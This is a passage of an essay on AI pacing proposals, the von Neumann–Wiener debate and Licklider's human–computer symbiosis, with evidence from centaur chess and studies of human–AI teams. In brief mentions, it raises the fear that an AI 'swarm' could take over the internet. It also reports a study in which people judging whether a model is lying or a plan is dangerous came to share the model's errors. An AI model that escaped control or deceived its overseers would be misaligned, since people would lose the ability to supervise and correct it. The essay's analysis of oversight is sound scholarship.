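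In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that he feared a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

He proposed three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others.

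Amodei thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He compared learning about dangerous models by studying the models of that period to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that an extra year or two would be far more useful now, since researchers can see in current models what can go wrong. His case rests on the value of a short delay, which von Neumann left out of his argument.

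Neither the letter nor Amodei's opening statement of his reasons and plan mentions von Neumann, and there is no sign that either borrowed from him. But the letter's signers described the same obstacle he did, that whoever holds back alone loses ground to those who do not. The obstacle also appears in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

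Amodei's position resembles von Neumann's in some ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on the choices of its builders and of the societies that govern it. Von Neumann also rejected a ban and put his hope in many correct decisions. The short post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* compares that advice with AI alignment research, though von Neumann also called for new political institutions.

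In his November essay Amodei asked for legislation including "speed limits" on self-improvement. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project considers several kinds of limit and prefers a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce. Its example is a limit of less than 1 per cent existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) per month. If the total risk stayed at 1 per cent every month, the risk would be about 11 per cent over a year (1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>) and 45 per cent over five years.

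### Who paused and who refused

For a while after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training, slowed other development and stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that US officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of a model.

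Within two days, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company supported Amodei's proposal to slow down the whole industry. President Trump rejected it and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), Alberto Romero quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which treated the plan as an attempt to hold back China's development and keep America in charge.

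The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) connects these refusals with a mathematical model of a race between two players. In the model, each side's behavior depends on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how much harm a loss of control would do, and how sure they are that the prize exists. The more a government thinks it would gain by winning, the less room there is for an agreement that serves both sides. The article also points out that Amodei wants the United States to slow down while increasing its lead over China. In the model, a rival that is behind stops racing when its fear of an accident grows, not when it has fewer chips.

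Verification is another problem. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap missiles that satellites could count. But the newspaper notes that, from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering routine questions.

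Von Neumann's argument about enforcement is therefore stronger for AI software than for nuclear weapons, but weaker for the equipment. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of scarce chips and a lot of electricity, both of which governments can monitor. Evaluators inside a company could see things that satellites can't, but only if the company or its government lets them in.

American law creates an obstacle that von Neumann did not consider. Holland & Knight warns that if rival companies agree to slow down, courts may treat the agreement as an illegal restriction of output, so the companies probably need the government's help even to restrain themselves. Some critics think courts would be right to be suspicious. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* (2026) argues that heavy regulation would protect established companies from new ones, and doubts the independence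 of evaluators such as Accenture, which Anthropic is paying $1 billion over five years.

Others object that the plan is too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that a company that races to the front to set a good example also makes its rivals race. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported in November that Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

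Von Neumann predicted that appeals for restraint would probably be ignored. He did not foresee that in 2026 the people with the most to gain from AI would listen to such appeals and make some themselves. But the companies' pauses were short and mostly followed accidents. The governments that could have imposed a longer pause on everyone declined, and in November speed limits were still only a proposal. His prediction has so far held for restraint that would make a country lose its lead, though not for the smaller pauses a company takes while it repairs something.

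### What historians have made of the two men

Steve Heims, the historian who introduced the reprint of Wiener's book, compared the two mathematicians in *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener* (1980). He presented von Neumann as at ease with generals and officials and trusting of formal reasoning and technical progress, and Wiener as an independent critic who asked what the work was for. Heims clearly sympathized with Wiener, and he had some reason to, since von Neumann had supported a preventive war. Life magazine's obituary reported that around 1950 von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union at once.

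Wiener, like von Neumann, thought that nobody could suppress the new techniques, so the contrast between them is useful but too neat on prohibition. They differed over how scientists should respond. Von Neumann stayed inside the government, while Wiener refused military work and warned the public. AI researchers still divide in this way. Amodei says he wondered for years whether to work in the field and decided that careful builders could make it safer. Jacob Coxon, who worked for him, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned people from outside.

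Ronald Kline, a historian of technology at Cornell University, gives a reason to be careful about calling Wiener a founder of AI. In *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), he describes how cybernetics became fashionable after the war, came to mean different things to different groups, and then lost its standing among American scientists. The founders of AI were partly trying to distance themselves from cybernetics. John McCarthy later said that he chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid either accepting Wiener as a guru or arguing with him. AI researchers therefore did not simply adopt Wiener's warning along with his mathematics, and in 2019 Russell could still treat Wiener's 1960 article as little known.

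Historians of ideas have long objected to looking for early versions of later doctrines in old texts. Quentin Skinner argued in 1969 that this confuses what a text came to mean for later readers with what its author was doing when he wrote it. In 1960 Wiener was writing about war games, automatic factories and a checkers program. His sentence can still be true of language models, but that does not show that he had anything like them in mind.

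Freethink complains instead that the press treated Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler and now treats other alarmed experts the same way, although Butler's and Wiener's prophecies both failed. This criticism is fair about Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment within ten to twenty years, but it does not apply to the sentence AI researchers quote, in which he set no date and only advised people to check the purpose of any machine they could not stop in time.

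## Has the partnership between people and machines lasted?

Unlike Wiener and von Neumann, who left warnings that later writers could debate, Licklider made a forecast that can be checked against later evidence. He expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances, before machines did most of the thinking alone.

Testing whether the partnership has lasted takes two comparisons. Researchers call it augmentation when a person with a computer does better than a person without one, and synergy when the pair does better than both the person alone and the computer alone. If there is augmentation but no synergy, the computer helps the person but would do at least as well alone.

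In the summary of his paper, Licklider predicted only augmentation, writing that the partnership would perform intellectual operations much more effectively "than man alone can perform them". But the interim he described also implies synergy, because the partnership would not be making the main advances if computers did better by themselves.

### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess is the clearest case because every game has a result and players have numerical ratings. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov tried what he called Advanced Chess, in which each player had a chess program running on a PC beside him and made the final decision on every move. He hoped "to create the highest level of chess ever played", he wrote in an essay excerpted in *On the rapid proliferation of powerful chess software* (2010).

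Kasparov's opponent was the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. When both played with computers, they drew 3–3. In another passage from the essay, which Teeming Multitudes (2010) quotes, Kasparov wrote that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to prove this. The match also could not show whether a person with a computer would beat a computer alone, because both men had computers.

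The "freestyle" tournaments that began online in 2005 were a better test, because anyone could enter with any combination of people and programs. Competitors called the mixed teams "centaurs". Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first tournament in the main series with three ordinary computers, although grandmasters with computers had also entered. Kasparov thought they won because they had a better method of working with their computers. An entry built around Hydra, a specialised chess computer, won the second tournament.

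In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, compared the teams with programs playing alone. He used Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013, to check the moves in 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005–2008 and 849 by programs in the same years. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than the programs'.

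Neither measure is ideal for finding out what a person adds. If a team found a better move than Stockfish's, Regan's method would count it as a disagreement and possibly an error. A team that consulted several programs might also agree with Stockfish more often without winning more games. His figures suggest that the best teams were at least competitive with the best programs until 2008, but not that they were clearly stronger.

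### When the human partner stopped helping

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), listed four ways a person could help a chess program. The person could steer its search towards promising moves, notice where two programs disagreed and make them look more closely, decide when a move deserved more time, or prepare a trap for an opponent whose program always opened the same way.

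All of these take time, so the value of the human partner depended on the speed of the game. Cowen wrote that around 2008 the best teams still beat programs in ninety-minute games, but that this might no longer be true by 2013. In games lasting a minute or less, people had been no help for some time. In correspondence chess, with about a day for each move, they still seemed useful. Cowen relied partly on opinions from an online forum and said the question needed more systematic testing.

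Chess programs were improving quickly. In *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), Regan put the best one's rating at about 3300, almost 450 points above any living person's. Under the usual rating formula, a player D points weaker expects to score 1/(1 + 10<sup>D/400</sup>) of the available points. For D = 450 this is about 0.07, or about 7 points in 100 games for the best person. The comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against one another. In the final of that year's main computer tournament, 53 of the 64 games were draws. A human partner has few chances to improve the results of a program that seldom loses.

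In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess from the rules alone and beat a leading conventional program within a day. Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) concluded that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to a chess team. The announcement did not show this, since AlphaZero had beaten another program, not a human–machine team. A more relevant result came from a freestyle tournament earlier that year, in which a program came first and the best team with a human member came third. Kasparov nevertheless said in 2017 that a centaur with a suitable operator could still beat the best computers.

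The last skill people contributed to centaur chess was deciding which program to trust when two disagreed. By 2024 a program was making that choice too, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). In correspondence chess, almost all games between the best players now end in draws, so even a helpful human partner rarely changes the result.

In tournament-speed chess, people therefore remained useful partners for roughly ten to fifteen years after computers had overtaken them. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) relays a claim by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who generalised from such cases that no combination of person and machine would stay useful for more than ten years. A reader objected that chess, unlike most human work, has a limited number of moves and hides nothing from the players. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not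 have used chess to argue that people would remain useful. This is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but it does not answer the objection. Chess shows that the period of useful partnership can end, but it is weak evidence of how long that period will last in medicine or physics, where nobody can test what works thousands of times a day.

### The meta-analysis of 2024

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well the two did together. Many experiments had several versions, which gave 370 results in all.

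They used a measure called Hedges' g to compare results as different as test scores and error rates. It is the difference between two average performances divided by the typical spread of individual performances, with a small correction for small samples. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, which is augmentation, with a g of 0.64. If performances follow a bell curve, the average combination would have done better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. But there was no synergy on average, because the combinations did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with a g of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

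The average covers very different results. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people who could see the AI's answers 69 per cent. That last group would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. When the same researchers asked people to identify birds in photographs, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

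Across all the experiments, combining people and AI helped when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and did harm when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. More than 95 per cent of the systems left the final decision to a person, so someone who judged this poorly could easily overrule a correct answer from the AI.

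The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, g was −0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it was 0.19. The difference is statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, as it is based on only 34 results. Creative work often requires both an idea and a lot of routine filling-in, which makes it easier to divide between a person and a computer. Licklider had proposed much the same division. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, so the 2024 analysis hardly tested his plan.

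*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human–AI collaboration, treats these results as a sobering test of a 60-year promise of symbiosis. That reading is fair to the idea of an interim but too harsh on Licklider's summary, which compared the partnership only with people alone. The experiments also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could attempt alone, while Licklider cared most about problems that people could not formulate without a computer's help.

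### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

People can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out whether its answers were right. Wiener had made much the same point about controlling machines. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most experiments had done little to help participants learn. Combined human–AI results were somewhat better in experiments that gave participants the correct outcomes, though the evidence is tentative. Explanations of the AI's reasoning were associated with synergy when participants also got this feedback, and with losses when they did not.

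Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis predated modern language models. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* of 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 estimate, so it does not show that partnerships have become worse since then.

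People and AI got better results when they handled different parts of a task, which supports the division of work Licklider wanted. But the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the division caused the improvement.

The 2026 analysis is an example of how the partnership is changing. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the question, the rules for including papers and the main calculations. AI agents then searched for papers, judged whether they met the rules and copied out the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions in the first screening and 83 per cent in the full reading. Licklider wanted computers to do the clerical work, but he would have had a person decide whether a paper was relevant.

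### Different mistakes that are hard to combine

A 2026 experiment helps explain why synergy is rare. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, questions on science, facts, long documents and deception. The model got 68.9 per cent right, and the majority answer from a group of people was right on 49.9 per cent. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it could have raised the score to 77.8 per cent. The researchers' rules for choosing the more confident answer raised it only to 69.3 per cent, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

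In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose tasks on which people and AI were closer in accuracy. They used 3,957 questions of the kind that might arise in supervising AI systems, such as whether a model is lying or a plan is dangerous. Groups of three people got 62.5 per cent right, and Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, got 65.3 per cent. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had given it would have scored 78 per cent. Across 260 combinations of tasks, models and methods, the best rule for choosing between the answers scored 0.3 percentage points lower on average than the better source alone.

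Letting people see the AI's suggestions did not solve the problem. Without help, the groups were right on 36.7 per cent of the questions Sonnet got wrong (about 500 questions). When Sonnet showed them three possible answers with reasons, this fell to 20.6 per cent (about 280). But they did better on the questions Sonnet got right, so their total score hardly changed. The suggestions made people's mistakes more like the model's, which defeats the purpose of having a person check it.

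Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison of groups working under different conditions does not prove that the suggestions caused the change. Participants in both experiments were online workers, and specialists might have caught more mistakes. But both experiments suggest that people struggle to know which source to trust when two disagree, as they did in freestyle chess.

People may still have advantages that such short questions do not measure. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (July 2026) lists reliability on long tasks, real novelty, learning from few examples, physical skill and calibration (knowing how likely one is to be right). Good calibration would help a person choose between their own answer and a machine's. Like the Fitts list of 1951, this list may not stay accurate for long.

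### Who directs the research

AI laboratories now report that their systems do much more than the routine work Licklider assigned to computers. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out a well-defined research task that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and, according to OpenAI, "still set our research priorities".

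People also step in during the work. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic reported later in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision. That was the figure for August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If the figure is accurate, Anthropic's staff have handed over a good deal of the work that Licklider reserved for people, because leading research normally includes deciding what to try next and whether it worked.

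Both companies were reporting on themselves, and both benefit from appearing to be ahead. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Neither figure measures synergy. To measure it, a laboratory would have to give similar projects to people alone, to AI alone and to the two together, then compare the results. A company may also keep people in charge because it does not trust its systems, whether or not human involvement improves the research.

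OpenAI's statement about priorities comes closest to Licklider's original plan. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", and by OpenAI's account they still did in September 2026. But a manager who chooses among projects an AI proposed, using results an AI summarised, has less control than one who thought of the projects. It is unclear from the statement which kind of manager OpenAI has.

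### A passing stage or a goal

In *Licklider 1960*, Andrej Karpathy (2023), an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, interpreted Licklider's partnership as a stage on the way to full automation. He wrote that the stage might be "transient" but long enough to be worth planning for. He thought Licklider had been right about its length, since computers had done the busywork and people the thinking for more than sixty years. He wrote that computers had begun to do some general thinking only in the previous year or so.

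Karpathy was more critical of Licklider's other forecasts, sometimes unfairly. He faulted Licklider for imagining teams drawing together around a large display, when most people came to work alone with a keyboard and mouse. But Licklider had proposed the wall display for people sharing control of several vehicles, and had described a separate desk display for one person. Karpathy is right that Licklider expected too much from handwriting, and that the military became a much smaller part of computing than Licklider had supposed.

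Writers on human-centred AI think designers should choose to preserve cooperation. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that a system can be highly automated and still leave people firmly in control. A digital camera, for instance, sets the focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to photograph and when. He prefers to see computers as powerful tools rather than teammates, so he would reject Licklider's comparison with two living partners. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson gave a different reason for cooperation in *The Turing Trap* (2022), which is that workers lose their bargaining power when machines replace them rather than assist them.

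Licklider's 1960 paper supports Karpathy's reading. He wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems". He wanted people to build it but gave no reason to keep it once machines could do better alone. Engelbart's open-ended plan better supports the idea of cooperation as a lasting goal.

The goal could still be right. Shneiderman and Brynjolfsson care about responsibility and power, and an experiment that measures only accuracy cannot show whether these are worth a few wrong answers.

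Chess players have already made a choice of this kind. Any phone can now beat the world champion, but people have kept competitive chess for themselves by banning computers during games rather than working with them. A hospital could not easily do the same, because its patients care more about a correct diagnosis than about who made it.
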